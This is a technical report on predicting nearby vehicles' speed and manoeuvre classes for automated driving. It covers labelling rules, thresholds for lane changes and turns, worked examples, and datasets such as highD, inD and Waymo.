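# Predicting what nearby drivers will do: speed and manoeuvre classification for automated vehicles

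## What the prediction is and what the car does with it

In automated driving, motion prediction means estimating what nearby road users will do over the next few seconds. An automated car needs these estimates because the safety of the path and speed it chooses now depends on where other vehicles will be a little later. The prediction can be a list of future positions or a short label such as "changing lanes to the left".

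On a street with two lanes in each direction, an automated car is in the left lane when a car some way ahead in the right lane slows down and drifts left. The driver ahead may be changing lanes to get round a parked van, swinging wide before turning right into a narrow side street, or looking at a phone and wandering. For the first second or so, these can look much the same from behind, but they call for different responses. A car that is changing lanes needs room, a car that is turning will slow down a good deal more and then leave the road, and a wandering car calls for little more than caution.

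The automated car in this scene, which makes the prediction and acts on it, is the *ego vehicle*. The car ahead is the *target vehicle*.

### From sensing to planning

Cameras, radar and laser scanners on the ego vehicle produce raw measurements many times a second. Perception software finds other vehicles in these measurements. Tracking software links the detections of each vehicle over time and estimates its position, speed and heading at each moment. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) call this step state estimation in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, a review of 200 models of driver behaviour. It is usually done with a form of the Kalman filter, which projects the last estimate forward and then corrects it with the new measurement. The result is the target's *motion history*, its recorded positions, speeds and headings over the last few seconds.

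Prediction starts from there. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as

p(ŝ from t+1 to t+T_f) = f(o from t−T_h to t)

*o* stands for what the sensors and the tracker have observed over the past T_h seconds, ŝ for the predicted states over the coming T_f seconds (the *prediction horizon*), and *f* for the prediction model. The left-hand side is a probability because the same past can lead to several futures. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane that allows both going straight and turning left. Its motion so far may not show which it will do.

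The *planner*, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, uses the predictions to discard paths that could end in a collision. Control software turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The whole chain then runs again with newer measurements.

Abdel Madjid and colleagues write that Waymo uses separate perception, prediction and planning components, which engineers can test one at a time, while Tesla forecasts from camera images with a single end-to-end learned model. They acknowledge that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms a company runs on the road.

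Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the tracker places the target forty centimetres too far left, the predictor receives what looks like the start of a drift. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks hide this problem because they give the predictor noise-free tracks and score it without a planner. A predictor that scores better on these benchmarks does not necessarily make the car drive better.

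### Two labels per vehicle

One compact form of prediction gives each target vehicle two labels. The *speed class* is keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop. The *path class* is straight, lane change left, lane change right, turn left or turn right. A *lane change* moves the vehicle to an adjacent lane of the same road, while a *turn* takes it into another road or a driveway. Four speed classes and five path classes make twenty possible pairs. In the scene above, the car avoiding the van is "decelerate, lane change left" and the car making for the side street is "decelerate, turn right". There is no class for wandering, so the wandering car is labelled "decelerate, straight".

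*Impromptu VLA* (Chi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same nine labels. Its dataset is for training *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The question lists the objects in the front camera's view, with the type, distance ahead, sideways offset and speed of each, and asks for one speed label and one path label per object. Much of the labelling is routine, and interesting cases are rare. One sample scene, at some roadworks, has 22 objects, most of them traffic cones and barriers, and the right answer is "stop, straight" for 21 of them and "keep, straight" for the other.

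The same words can describe the ego vehicle's own plan. Chi and colleagues found that a model could confuse its plan for the ego vehicle with its forecast for the other vehicles, because both had the same format. They fixed this by wrapping each kind of answer in its own marker.

The nine labels are not a standard either. *OccVLA* (2025), another vision-language driving system, has three speed classes and treats "stop" as a direction, so a vehicle that stops halfway through a turn can be labelled as stopping or turning, but not both. *Senna* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the path only as left, straight or right, which gives a lane change to the left and a left turn the same label. Its successor, *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), separates them by using all five path classes, although its published scores still group the results under straight, left and right. Labelling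 rules determine where one class ends and another begins, and at how many metres or degrees.

A label contains much less information than a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of future positions with times attached. "Lane change left" leaves out when the car will cross the line and how sharply. Jiang and colleagues accept that loss because vision-language models are poor at exact numbers, and choosing among a few words is closer to what they learned from text. In their system, the language model picks the words for the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and a separate network computes the positions.

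### Intention, manoeuvre and trajectory

Three different things go under the name of "what the other car will do", and papers often run them together.

An *intention* is what the driver means to do, and no sensor on another car can measure it. Brown and colleagues model each driver as having a physical state (position, orientation, velocity) and an internal state (goals, habits and the driver's understanding of the traffic). Estimating an intention means inferring part of the internal state from outside the car.

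A *manoeuvre* is a vehicle's movement described as a unit, such as a lane change, a left turn or a stop. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) adopts the definition "a physical movement or series of moves requiring skill and care". Anyone with a recording can tell afterwards whether a manoeuvre happened, though people may disagree about when it began. The trajectory is the exact course of the movement. One manoeuvre can follow many trajectories, since a driver can change lanes quickly or gradually.

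A driver's intention, manoeuvre and trajectory can easily differ. A driver who wants to change lanes but sees a lorry in the mirror and stays put has the intention but performs no manoeuvre. A driver distracted by a phone can drift sideways without intending to. A driver who means to turn right in eight seconds is, over a three-second horizon, only slowing down in a straight line. A predictor that outputs "decelerate, straight" is then correct about the manoeuvre but does not identify the intention to turn.

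In *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the field used "behaviour prediction" and "intention prediction" interchangeably, and tried to distinguish them. On their account, both can work from the same input, but intention prediction estimates what the driver intends to do. Because an intention exists before the behaviour, a correct estimate gives earlier warning. Intentions are hard to check, though, because a recording can confirm a manoeuvre or a trajectory but not an intention that was never carried out. The speed class and the path class are therefore best read as labels for manoeuvres, even where a paper calls the task "motion intention prediction", as both Jiang and colleagues and Chi and colleagues do.

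Predicting what other drivers will do can also be confused with predicting what a car's own driver will do. Some systems do the latter, usually to warn that driver, and they can use evidence that is unavailable for other cars. Lefèvre and colleagues list one lane-change predictor that combined radar, a forward camera, a camera tracking the driver's head, and signals from the car's internal data network. Others in their comparison used the steering angle or the position of the pedals. To predict another driver, the ego vehicle has only the target car's movement, its position on the road, its indicators and brake lights, and whatever can be inferred from the surrounding traffic. This report covers that harder problem, and results that rely on data from inside the target car do not carry over to it.

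Older surveys sort prediction methods by what they assume about the target vehicle. Lefèvre and colleagues divide them into three levels. Physics-based models extend the current motion, for instance at constant speed and heading. They need little computation but are reliable for less than a second, because they don't account for changes such as a driver braking and then turning. Manoeuvre-based models first identify the manoeuvre and then predict motion to match. They predict further ahead, but they treat each vehicle as if it were alone on the road, an assumption that fails worst at junctions. Interaction-aware models let the vehicles influence one another. In 2014 there were few of these, and computing all the possible trajectories with them took too long for use in a moving car. *A Fleet Learning Architecture for Enhanced Behavior Predictions during Challenging External Conditions* (2020)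 still uses this division and also sorts methods by output: manoeuvres, positions, or a hybrid of both. Wang and colleagues now put deep learning in its own category.

### What the planner does with a label

An ego vehicle joining a motorway from a slip road has to choose a gap between two cars in the lane it is entering. Whether it can use a gap depends mostly on the speed class of the rear car. If that car accelerates, the gap closes, and if it decelerates, the driver is probably making room. Brown and colleagues describe models built for this question, and others for the reverse case, in which the target is merging and the model estimates which gap it will take.

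In a *cut-in*, a vehicle from the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. Both the path class and how early it arrives matter here. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, contains two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as benchmarks for automated cars. One model treats the neighbouring car as just wandering while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane. Once the car goes beyond that, the model allows 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to get to the brake, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. At 25 metres per second, the ego vehicle covers about 29 metres during those two delays.

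In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They reconstructed each event, removed the human driver's braking and let the model respond instead. One model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the events. The other mostly braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The sample is small, and it includes only near-crashes, so every human driver in it had avoided a collision. Still, braking too late and braking too early are the failures to expect from any rule that waits for a car to move a certain distance sideways. According to Olleja and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is specifying in an algorithm when a driver would consider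 another car's lane change to have begun. A good path-class prediction would supply that judgement before the car has moved very far.

To turn across an oncoming lane, an automated vehicle needs to predict the other vehicle's path as well as its speed. Fang and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle turning left at a junction, which has to estimate whether another vehicle will go straight on or turn left. An oncoming vehicle that goes straight will pass through the space the ego vehicle needs, but if it turns left, the two can often turn at the same time. The other vehicle may slow down in either case, so the speed class alone is not enough. A wrong path class could put the ego vehicle in front of an oncoming car.

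Labels also help software predict trajectories. A car near a junction could end up in many places over four or five seconds, and a predictor that has to cover all of them will be vague about each. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) describes several ways of using an estimated manoeuvre to narrow the possibilities. Houenou and colleagues' software detects the manoeuvre, generates long-range trajectories that fit it, and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Deo and Trivedi use a neural network to estimate probabilities for the target's future locations from its current state and the estimated manoeuvre. If the software commits to "turn right" when the car is changing lanes, the correct trajectory will be excluded. Many methods therefore keep a probability for every manoeuvre instead of keeping only the most likely one, and Brown and colleagues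 found this to be the most common choice among the models they reviewed.

The last use of the labels is to explain the car's behaviour to people. A passenger or an engineer can check "Slowing down because the car on the right is changing into this lane" against the view through the windscreen, which they can't do with a column of coordinates. Song and colleagues use a vision-language model that gives the decision as readable labels for the ego vehicle's own speed and path, and a trajectory planner that carries it out. The labels are only informative if the planner follows them. To test this, they converted each planned trajectory back into labels and compared these with the stated decision using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches. Their earlier system averaged 0.637. Training the two parts to agree raised the score to 0.760, a clear improvement,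 but in many cases the planned trajectory still doesn't match the stated decision.

The written explanations are less trustworthy than the labels. To make training examples, Jiang and colleagues told a language model what the car did next, such as accelerating and turning left, and asked it to explain why. A model trained on these answers learns to give plausible reasons for a movement, which may not be the real ones.

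## Choosing the classes and writing the labelling rules

A recording of traffic contains positions, speeds and headings, but no classes. Before anyone can train or check a classifier, someone has to label the stretches of each car's track, for example as a lane change or a turn. In a large dataset, a programmer usually writes a rule to label every track, and the rule's output becomes the "true" class. A different rule would change the true class for some cars, and some correct predictions would become wrong.

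A labelling rule must specify the classes, the numerical thresholds that separate them, the moment that counts as the manoeuvre, and how far into the future a label extends. Many published rules label the movement of the ego vehicle, for which the position data are best. Most of these rules can also be applied to a target vehicle, because they need only a track and a map, and a tracker can supply the track.

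### Which classes to have

Motorway studies usually use three path classes: keeping the lane, changing to the left and changing to the right. These cover nearly all manoeuvres on a motorway. *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues, 2019) uses them for German motorways, and *A Novel Temporal Multi-Gate Mixture-of-Experts Approach* (Yuan, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) uses them for a motorway stretch filmed by drones. Three classes are too few in a town, because a car turning into a side street would have to be labelled as keeping its lane or changing it.

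The nine labels from the first section solve this by adding turns. *EventDrive* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the four speed classes, but its path classes for the ego vehicle are only left turn, right turn, straight and unknown, so a lane change has to be labelled as one of those. *DriveAgent-R1* (2025) includes an explicit instruction to count lane changes and small heading corrections as left or right turns. Merging these classes may be good enough for the ego vehicle's own plan, but it is a poor choice for predicting other cars, because nobody can count how often a model mistakes a lane change for a turn when both have the same label.

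*LOKI* (Girase, Gang and colleagues, 2021) has separate classes for lane changes and turns. Its vehicle classes, for street recordings from Tokyo, are moving, stopped, parking, lane change, turn left and turn right. The lane-change class does not specify a direction, and speed and path share one list, so a car cannot be labelled as both stopped and about to turn. *TB-Bench*, a set of questions about dashcam video, has one question about lane changes and another about turns, so the answers can record both for the same car.

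*Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses the finest division, with six speed classes and 16 path classes. The path classes include separate ones for changing lanes, merging out of an ending lane, and nudging round an obstacle within the lane. Dividing manoeuvres this finely leaves some classes with very few examples, such as the nudge to the right, which has ten.

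| Scheme | Vehicle labelled | Speed classes | Path classes | What decides the path class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirthmüller and colleagues | The recording car, described only by what an outsider could observe | None | Follow lane, lane change left or right | Car's centre crosses a lane marking within 5 s |
| Chi and colleagues | Targets and ego | Keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop | Straight, lane change left or right, turn left or right | A vision-language model, with people checking |
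| *OccVLA* | Ego | Maintain, accelerate, decelerate | Straight, lane change left or right, turn left or right, stop | GPT-4o, given the path on a lane map, with people checking |
| Lu and colleagues | Ego and targets | Keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop | Ego: left turn, right turn, straight, unknown. Targets: left, right, straight, unknown | Sideways displacement over 5 s (ego) or 1 s (targets) |
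| *TB-Bench* | Targets; ego for turns only | None | Lane change left, right or none; separately, turn left, right or straight | Map lane numbers for lane changes; heading change above 25° in 1.6 s for turns |
| Girase and colleagues | Targets | Moving and stopped, in the same list as the path | Parking, lane change, turn left or right | People annotating each frame |
| Bao and colleagues | Ego | Stationary, starting, stopping, accelerating, decelerating, cruising | 16, including lane change, merge, branch, turn and U-turn | A lane map where there is one, otherwise captions, older labels or the car's motion |

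Even left and right need a definition. In *TB-Bench* they are the target driver's left and right, so an oncoming car that changes lanes to its right moves towards the ego vehicle's left. Lu and colleagues use the ego vehicle's left and right for every target, so a car that crosses a junction from right to left without turning can count as "left".

It is easy to make mistakes in labelling rules. As printed, the lane-change rule in *TB-Bench* gives "right" when the car's old lane is to the right of its new one, which means the car moved left. The mistake may be only in the paper. If it were also in the code, a model could learn the reversed labels and still score well on test data with the same reversal.

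### Where one speed class ends

The limits used to define speed classes differ a good deal between papers. *DriveMA* (2026) derives its limits by clustering recorded drives. A car is labelled as decelerating if its speed falls by at least about 0.45 m/s every second, and "stop" covers any car that stays below 1.33 m/s and moves less than about two metres. Bao and colleagues instead compare the average speed in the first and last second of a segment, and require a difference of 10 km/h.

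A car that brakes gently from 10 m/s, losing 0.5 m/s each second for four seconds, is decelerating under the first rule. The second rule classes it as cruising because the two averages differ by only 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h).

Labels vary even more for a car creeping along a queue at 0.4 m/s for four seconds. *DriveMA* labels it "stop". Bao and colleagues, whose limit for standing still is 0.3 m/s, label it "cruising". *MindDrive* (2025), where a stopped car must be slower than 0.05 m/s, labels it "maintain slow speed".

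"Stop" can also mean either that the car is standing still or that it is about to. Lu and colleagues label a window "stop" only if every speed in it stays near zero, so a car that brakes from 10 m/s to a standstill is labelled "decelerate". Yet in their question about the ego vehicle, they define "stop" as coming to a halt, so a model that applied that definition would give the wrong answer in this case. Bao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using separate classes for "stationary", "stopping" and "starting". With only four classes, it seems better to define "stop" by the speed at the end of the horizon, since a planner waiting to pull out mostly needs a prediction of whether the approaching car will stop.

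### A lane change, a turn and a bend

Path thresholds can do more damage, as a small calculation shows. A car changes lanes in town at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The lane is W = 3.5 m wide and the change takes T = 4 s, which is within the three to five seconds that Wirthmüller and colleagues give as usual. A smooth sideways movement is

y(t) = (W/2)(1 − cos(πt/T))

The sideways position starts at zero and ends at 3.5 m, with no sideways speed at either end. The sideways speed is (πW/2T) sin(πt/T), which peaks halfway through at about 1.37 m/s. At that point, the car's heading relative to the lane is arcsin(1.37/5), or about 16 degrees.

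A second car turns into a side street at the same speed, 5 m/s, on a radius of 10 m. Its heading changes by speed divided by radius, which is 0.5 radians per second, or about 46 degrees in 1.6 seconds. A third car follows a bend of 30 m radius at 9 m/s, and its heading changes by about 27 degrees in the same time. It has stayed in its lane and on the same road, so its path class should be "straight".

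| Movement | Right path class | Largest heading change in 1.6 s | Sideways displacement in 5 s | Against the lane centrelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change at 5 m/s | Lane change | 15° | 3.5 m | Moves from one to the next |
| Same lane change at 3 m/s | Lane change | 26° | 3.5 m | Moves from one to the next |
| Turn, 10 m radius, 5 m/s | Turn | 46° | 19 m | Follows one through the junction into another road |
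| Bend, 30 m radius, 9 m/s | Straight | 27° | 28 m | Stays on its own |

The 25-degree limit in *TB-Bench* correctly separates the turn from the faster lane change. But it also labels the bend as a turn, along with the lane change at 3 m/s, a normal speed in a queue. Raising the limit to 30 degrees would fix both errors, though a car following a tighter bend would still be labelled as turning.

Sideways displacement is a worse measure because the car on the bend ends up further to the side than the car that turned, so no threshold can accept the turn and reject the bend. The lane change, at 3.5 m, is wrongly labelled either "straight" or a turn, depending on the threshold, which Lu and colleagues describe only as fixed. Over the one-second window they use for target vehicles, a car moves 1.3 m sideways in the middle of the lane change and 1.2 m at the start of the turn, which is practically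 the same.

Heading is also a poor guide to lane changes because the same lane change produces a smaller heading change at higher speed. *StyleDrive* (2025) infers the direction of a lane change from a heading change of more than 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees. A four-second lane change at 5 m/s just exceeds this threshold, but at a motorway speed of 25 m/s its peak heading is only about 3 degrees, well below the threshold.

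Measuring against the lane centreline removes most of these errors. If the rule subtracts the centreline's direction from the car's heading, the bend no longer affects the result, because the car and the lane curve together. The lane change appears as a sideways offset that grows until the neighbouring centreline is nearer. However, detailed lane maps also contain lanes through junctions, and a turning car follows one of these as closely as the third car follows its bend. To recognise the turn, the rule must also check that the lane runs through a junction and joins another road.

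Bao and colleagues use both kinds of information. At each moment, they give every lane the car might be in a penalty based on the car's sideways distance from it and the difference in heading. They add a penalty for moving between lanes, which depends on how the map connects them. A standard algorithm then finds the sequence of lanes with the lowest total penalty. When they have the car's positions and headings but no map, they label turns, U-turns and lane keeping and leave out lane changes.

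Even rules that use centrelines can depend on raw headings. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) assigns each car to a nearby centreline but, to exclude turns, keeps only lane changes in which the headings before and after differ by less than 0.2 radians. On a bend of 100 m radius, a car at 9 m/s turns through 0.36 radians during a four-second lane change, so the filter would discard that lane change.

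Yuan and colleagues ran into the same problem on their motorway. They write that the usual sign of a coming lane change is a sideways speed above 0.1 m/s. In their drone footage, the lane lines themselves shift sideways by about 8 m over the stretch, which cars take about 26 seconds to drive, so a car keeping perfectly to its lane seems to move sideways at about 0.3 m/s. They therefore changed the limits to 0.3 m/s for a change to the right and zero for a change to the left. These limits suit only that stretch of road in that set of images, and measuring sideways speed relative to the lane line would have made the adjustment unnecessary.

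Some projects have a language model choose the label. The instructions in *SteerVLA* (2026) treat following a curve as continuing straight, crossing a lane marking as most likely a lane change, and a change of course above 50 degrees as likely a turn. The first rule prevents a car following a bend from being labelled as turning. But a car that crosses a marking and also turns through 60 degrees fits two of the descriptions, and nobody can predict which label it will get.

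### Which moment counts as the manoeuvre

A lane change takes several seconds, so the labelling rules must specify when it starts. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) sets the start when the sideways speed first exceeds 0.34 m/s. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) requires the car to be 0.2 m from the lane centre and to keep moving the same way for another half second. Yuan and colleagues divide the lane change into a decision stage, whose start is determined by the sideways speed, and an execution stage, which starts when the front of the car touches the lane boundary. Wirthmüller and colleagues define the lane change as the moment when the car's centre has just crossed the marking.

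Applied to the lane change at 5 m/s, by a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, these rules give the following times:

| Rule | Time after the car starts to move sideways |
|---|---|
| Sideways speed above 0.1 m/s | 0.1 s |
| Sideways speed above 0.34 m/s | 0.3 s |
| 0.2 m from the lane centre, and still moving | 0.6 s |
| Front corner touches the marking | 0.9 s |
| Centre crosses the marking | 2.0 s |

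The five rules give five different start times for the same lane change, spread over almost two seconds. A claim that a model predicts lane changes "two seconds ahead" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule. If the lane change starts when the car crosses the marking, two seconds ahead is when this car begins to move sideways, and a model could get close to that figure by detecting the movement quickly. Under the 0.1 m/s rule, the model would have to predict the lane change before any sideways movement is visible.

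Rules that mark the start of a lane change early, such as a lateral speed threshold of 0.1 m/s, also pick up a good deal of ordinary drifting and measurement noise. Crossing the lane marking happens later, but two people looking at the same recording will rarely disagree about when it occurs. It is probably the better anchor for a label, provided everyone remembers that the manoeuvre began earlier.

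Bao and colleagues combined labels from seven datasets, in which the start and end times of a manoeuvre could differ by several seconds, so they kept only the core of each manoeuvre for training. For lane changes taken from maps, the core runs from 1.5 seconds before the crossing to 1 second after it. For turns, it is the middle 80 per cent of the heading change. Frames outside the core have no path label. This suits their purpose of recognising manoeuvres in recorded video, but the opening moments matter most for prediction, and in the example the core leaves out the first half second.

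### How far ahead a label reaches

For prediction, the label at each moment has to describe the future. Wirthmüller and colleagues go through the recording and calculate, at every moment, the time until the car next crosses the marking on its left, t_L, and on its right, t_R. With a horizon of 5 seconds, the label is

- lane change left, if t_L ≤ 5 s and t_L < t_R
- lane change right, if t_R ≤ 5 s and t_R < t_L
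- lane following, otherwise

They chose five seconds because lane changes usually last three to five, and because other researchers use the same limit.

Suppose a classifier predicts "lane change left" 5.2 seconds before the car crosses the marking. The driver does change lanes, so the prediction was right and usefully early. But t_L is 5.2, which is above the limit, so the true class at that moment is lane following and the prediction counts as a false alarm. The same prediction 0.2 seconds later would count as correct. Wirthmüller and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower their scores. Leaving about a second just above the limit unlabelled would remove the worst of this problem.

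The rule also labels some straight driving as a lane change and some sideways movement as lane following. In the worked example, the car starts to move sideways two seconds before it crosses the marking, so it is still driving straight for the first three of the five seconds labelled "lane change left". During those three seconds, a classifier can predict the lane change only from the surroundings, such as a slow lorry ahead. Once the car's centre has crossed the marking, the label returns to lane following because the next crossing is a long way off, although the car will keep moving sideways for another two seconds.

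Other schemes use a shorter horizon. Girase and colleagues take the action that annotators marked 0.8 seconds later as the vehicle's current intention, and Lu and colleagues use one second for target vehicles. These labels are easier to predict because the manoeuvre has often already begun, but they give the planner little time. In the sample questions from Chi and colleagues, the one about the ego vehicle's plan covers the next three seconds, but the one about other objects has no stated period, so "turn right" could be correct whether a car will turn in two seconds or eight.

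A long horizon can also contain more than one manoeuvre. In *DriveVLM* (2024), annotators labelled each scene with a sequence of actions chosen from 17 kinds, and most scenes needed two or three actions. *DriveMA* can divide the horizon into chunks and label each one, but by default it uses one label for the whole horizon.

*Autoregressive Meta-Actions for Unified Controllable Trajectory Generation* (2025) goes furthest by labelling every frame. Its test measured whether the generated trajectory carried out a requested manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.635 with one label per long interval and 0.718 with one label per frame. This is some evidence that a single label over several seconds describes the motion poorly, though the experiment tested trajectory generation, not label prediction.

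### Cases that resist a single label

One such case is the car, described in the first section, that swings left before turning right into a narrow street. If its centre crosses the marking, a rule like that of Wirthmüller and colleagues labels the movement a lane change left, but a rule based on the whole manoeuvre labels it a turn right, which is the label the planner needs.

A car moving into a *turn bay*, a short extra lane for turning traffic, changes lanes and then turns a few seconds later. Bao and colleagues have a separate class, "branch", for entering a lane that diverges from the current path, such as a turn bay or a motorway exit. With five path classes, the labelling rule needs an order of priority. Labelling the first manoeuvre is simple and fits the definitions, but this choice has to be written into the rule, or annotators will label these cars inconsistently. These cars should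 also be counted separately, because mistaking a lane change for a turn is most excusable in their case.

A stopped car has no path to measure, so leaving its path class empty is safer than labelling it "straight". Bao and colleagues give stopped cars no path class, Lu and colleagues use "unknown", and *SteerVLA* has a class for completely stationary vehicles. Chi and colleagues label stationary objects "stop, straight". That is harmless for a traffic cone, but for a car waiting in the middle of a junction to turn left, it trains the model to predict "straight" where the difference between turning and going straight matters.

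A U-turn fits none of the five path classes. The car neither moves to an adjacent lane in its own direction nor leaves the road. A rule based on heading will label it a turn, which lets the planner allow for a wide swing but doesn't indicate that the car will come back the other way. Both *SteerVLA* and Bao et al. have a U-turn class.

Aborted manoeuvres tend to disappear from the data. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) removes any track with two lane changes in opposite directions less than five seconds apart, mainly because they are likely to be annotation noise. Many probably are, but a driver who changes lanes, sees a motorcycle and swerves back leaves the same record, so that track is removed too. If the driver turns back before the car's centre reaches the marking, the crossing rule labels the whole manoeuvre "lane following". A classifier trained on that label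 learns to treat a car drifting a metre towards the next lane as ordinary lane following.

### How far people agree

Researchers usually check doubtful labels by hand, so it matters how well people agree with one another. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* measured this for DAAD-X, a dataset for predicting what a car's own driver will do. Ten annotators with driving experience, trained to look at cues such as lane structure and surrounding vehicles, labelled the manoeuvre in each video. On average, 4.04 per cent of the videos had ambiguous annotations, but the rate varied by manoeuvre: 6.93 per cent for left lane changes, 1.06 per cent for right lane changes, 2.67 per cent for left turns, zero for right turns and 6.40 per cent for U-turns. Ambiguous cases went to a majority vote. Removing the videos that remained doubtful, along with corrupted files, left 1,568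 of the 1,725 videos.

Annotators mostly agree, and they find turns easier to label than lane changes. Agreement is probably lower for target vehicles, though, because these annotators were judging the car that carried the cameras and could watch the manoeuvre to its end. A target vehicle may be forty metres away and half hidden behind a van. The percentages also measure agreement on which manoeuvre it was, and agreement on when it started may well be lower.

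Labels that come from a model need more correction. *OccVLA* reports that every label on its main dataset was inspected and about 20 per cent of the data was refined. In Chi and colleagues' study, annotators accepted, rejected or lightly edited a vision-language model's output. The study's accuracy figures for that model cover the type of scene, such as roadworks, but not the motion labels.

At least one doubtful label remains. In the sample scene at the roadworks, the ego vehicle is labelled "keep, right turn", but its recorded path runs 27 metres forward and drifts 0.67 metres to the left. The accompanying written explanation also gives reasons for driving straight on.

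## Choosing the data

The choice of data determines which mistakes a test can reveal, because a labelling rule can only find manoeuvres that the recording contains. If a test set has lane changes but no turns, a classifier has no chance to confuse the two, and even a perfect score does not show how it would perform on a street with both.

Most studies of other vehicles use cameras above a motorway or junction, or sensors on a test car driving through traffic. Other studies use cameras inside the cabin to predict what the car's own driver will do.

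### Motorways filmed from above

NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is the oldest of the widely used datasets. The US Department of Transportation made it by filming traffic from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. The recordings from its two motorway sites, both in California, total 90 minutes and include 9,206 vehicles, according to *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018). Traffic was dense, and no vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h. Drivers in such traffic brake and accelerate often, so NGSIM has many examples for the speed classes.

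Its tracks are unreliable, however. Krajewski and colleagues show bounding boxes that miss their vehicles, impossible accelerations, and cars driving side by side whose tracks end up in the same lane and seem to collide. A sideways error that large could easily look like a lane change.

For the highD dataset, Krajewski and colleagues flew a drone beside German motorways near Cologne. They recorded 16.5 hours of traffic at six sites, capturing about 110,000 vehicles with position errors of a few centimetres. They used a rule to detect lane changes and found more than 11,000, but only 5,600 are complete because the camera covers just 420 metres of road.

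The short view also limits prediction. Half the vehicles are visible for less than 13.6 seconds. A predictor that needs three seconds of history and predicts five seconds ahead can be tested during 5.6 seconds of a 13.6-second track. In the last five seconds before a car leaves the picture, we can't tell whether it was about to change lanes, so those moments are best left unlabelled. The weather was always sunny and calm, and the data files don't include indicators or brake lights, which a real ego vehicle could detect.

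highD has little merging traffic. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) describes its sites as free of ramps, though *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes* (2021) counts three recordings out of 60 at merging sections. A companion set, exiD, covers motorway entries and exits at seven German sites. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* and *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) both give its size as 69,172 vehicles in about 16 hours. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (2023) gives 19 hours and does not explain the difference.

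### Junctions filmed from above

The same group in Aachen filmed four local junctions without traffic lights for inD. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) reports ten hours of footage and more than 11,500 road users, over 5,000 of them pedestrians and cyclists. That paper predates the final count, which probably explains why *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) gives 13,599 road users for the same four junctions.

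The smallest area in view is 80 metres long. At the 50 km/h limit, a car crosses it in under six seconds, which is too short for three seconds of history and a five-second horizon. Turning cars slow down and stay in view longer. Keeping only complete eight-second tracks will therefore discard many of the cars going straight on and make turns look more common than they are.

*INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes drone recordings of traffic at eleven places in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria: five roundabouts, four junctions and two merging sections. Zhan and colleagues chose busy places and times to capture drivers competing for space. One recording shows a slight collision between two cars turning right, and they suggest that one driver may have expected the other to go straight on. *Scene-Extrapolation* (2024) describes the INTERACTION samples as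 40 steps at ten steps a second, which leaves only four seconds for the observed history and the prediction horizon together.

Fixed cameras record hundreds of cars that approach the same spot in much the same way and then do different things, so a model can learn how often each outcome follows. Zhan and colleagues point out that a test car driving around a city may record only one example of a given approach.

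### Recordings from a moving car

nuScenes, Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2 come from test cars with cameras and laser scanners. Turns and lane changes occur on the same drives, and the recordings have the gaps that a real ego vehicle has to deal with. Tracks break off when a target goes out of range or behind a lorry.

These datasets were designed for predicting trajectories, so they come without manoeuvre labels, as Fang and colleagues note for nuScenes and the original Argoverse. Anyone who wants manoeuvre classes has to write a rule to assign them. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for one file of the Waymo data in *LSTM-based lane change prediction using Waymo open motion dataset*. They matched vehicle positions to the lane map and found 1,477 lane changes among 5,503 fully tracked objects.

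That is more than one lane change for every four objects within nine seconds, compared with about one for every ten vehicles in highD. City traffic may explain some of the difference, but some of the lane changes may really be turns. Lanes cross and overlap inside junctions, where a simple matching rule can jump from one lane to another, and Fu and colleagues mention no safeguard against this.

People labelled the data in both LOKI and EMT. Girase and colleagues recorded LOKI in central Tokyo. Its 644 scenes average 12.6 seconds and total a little over two hours. EMT consists of 57 minutes of dashcam video from Abu Dhabi, Dubai and the roads between them. Its small size is understandable, since annotating each video of at most three minutes took about 70 hours (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2025).

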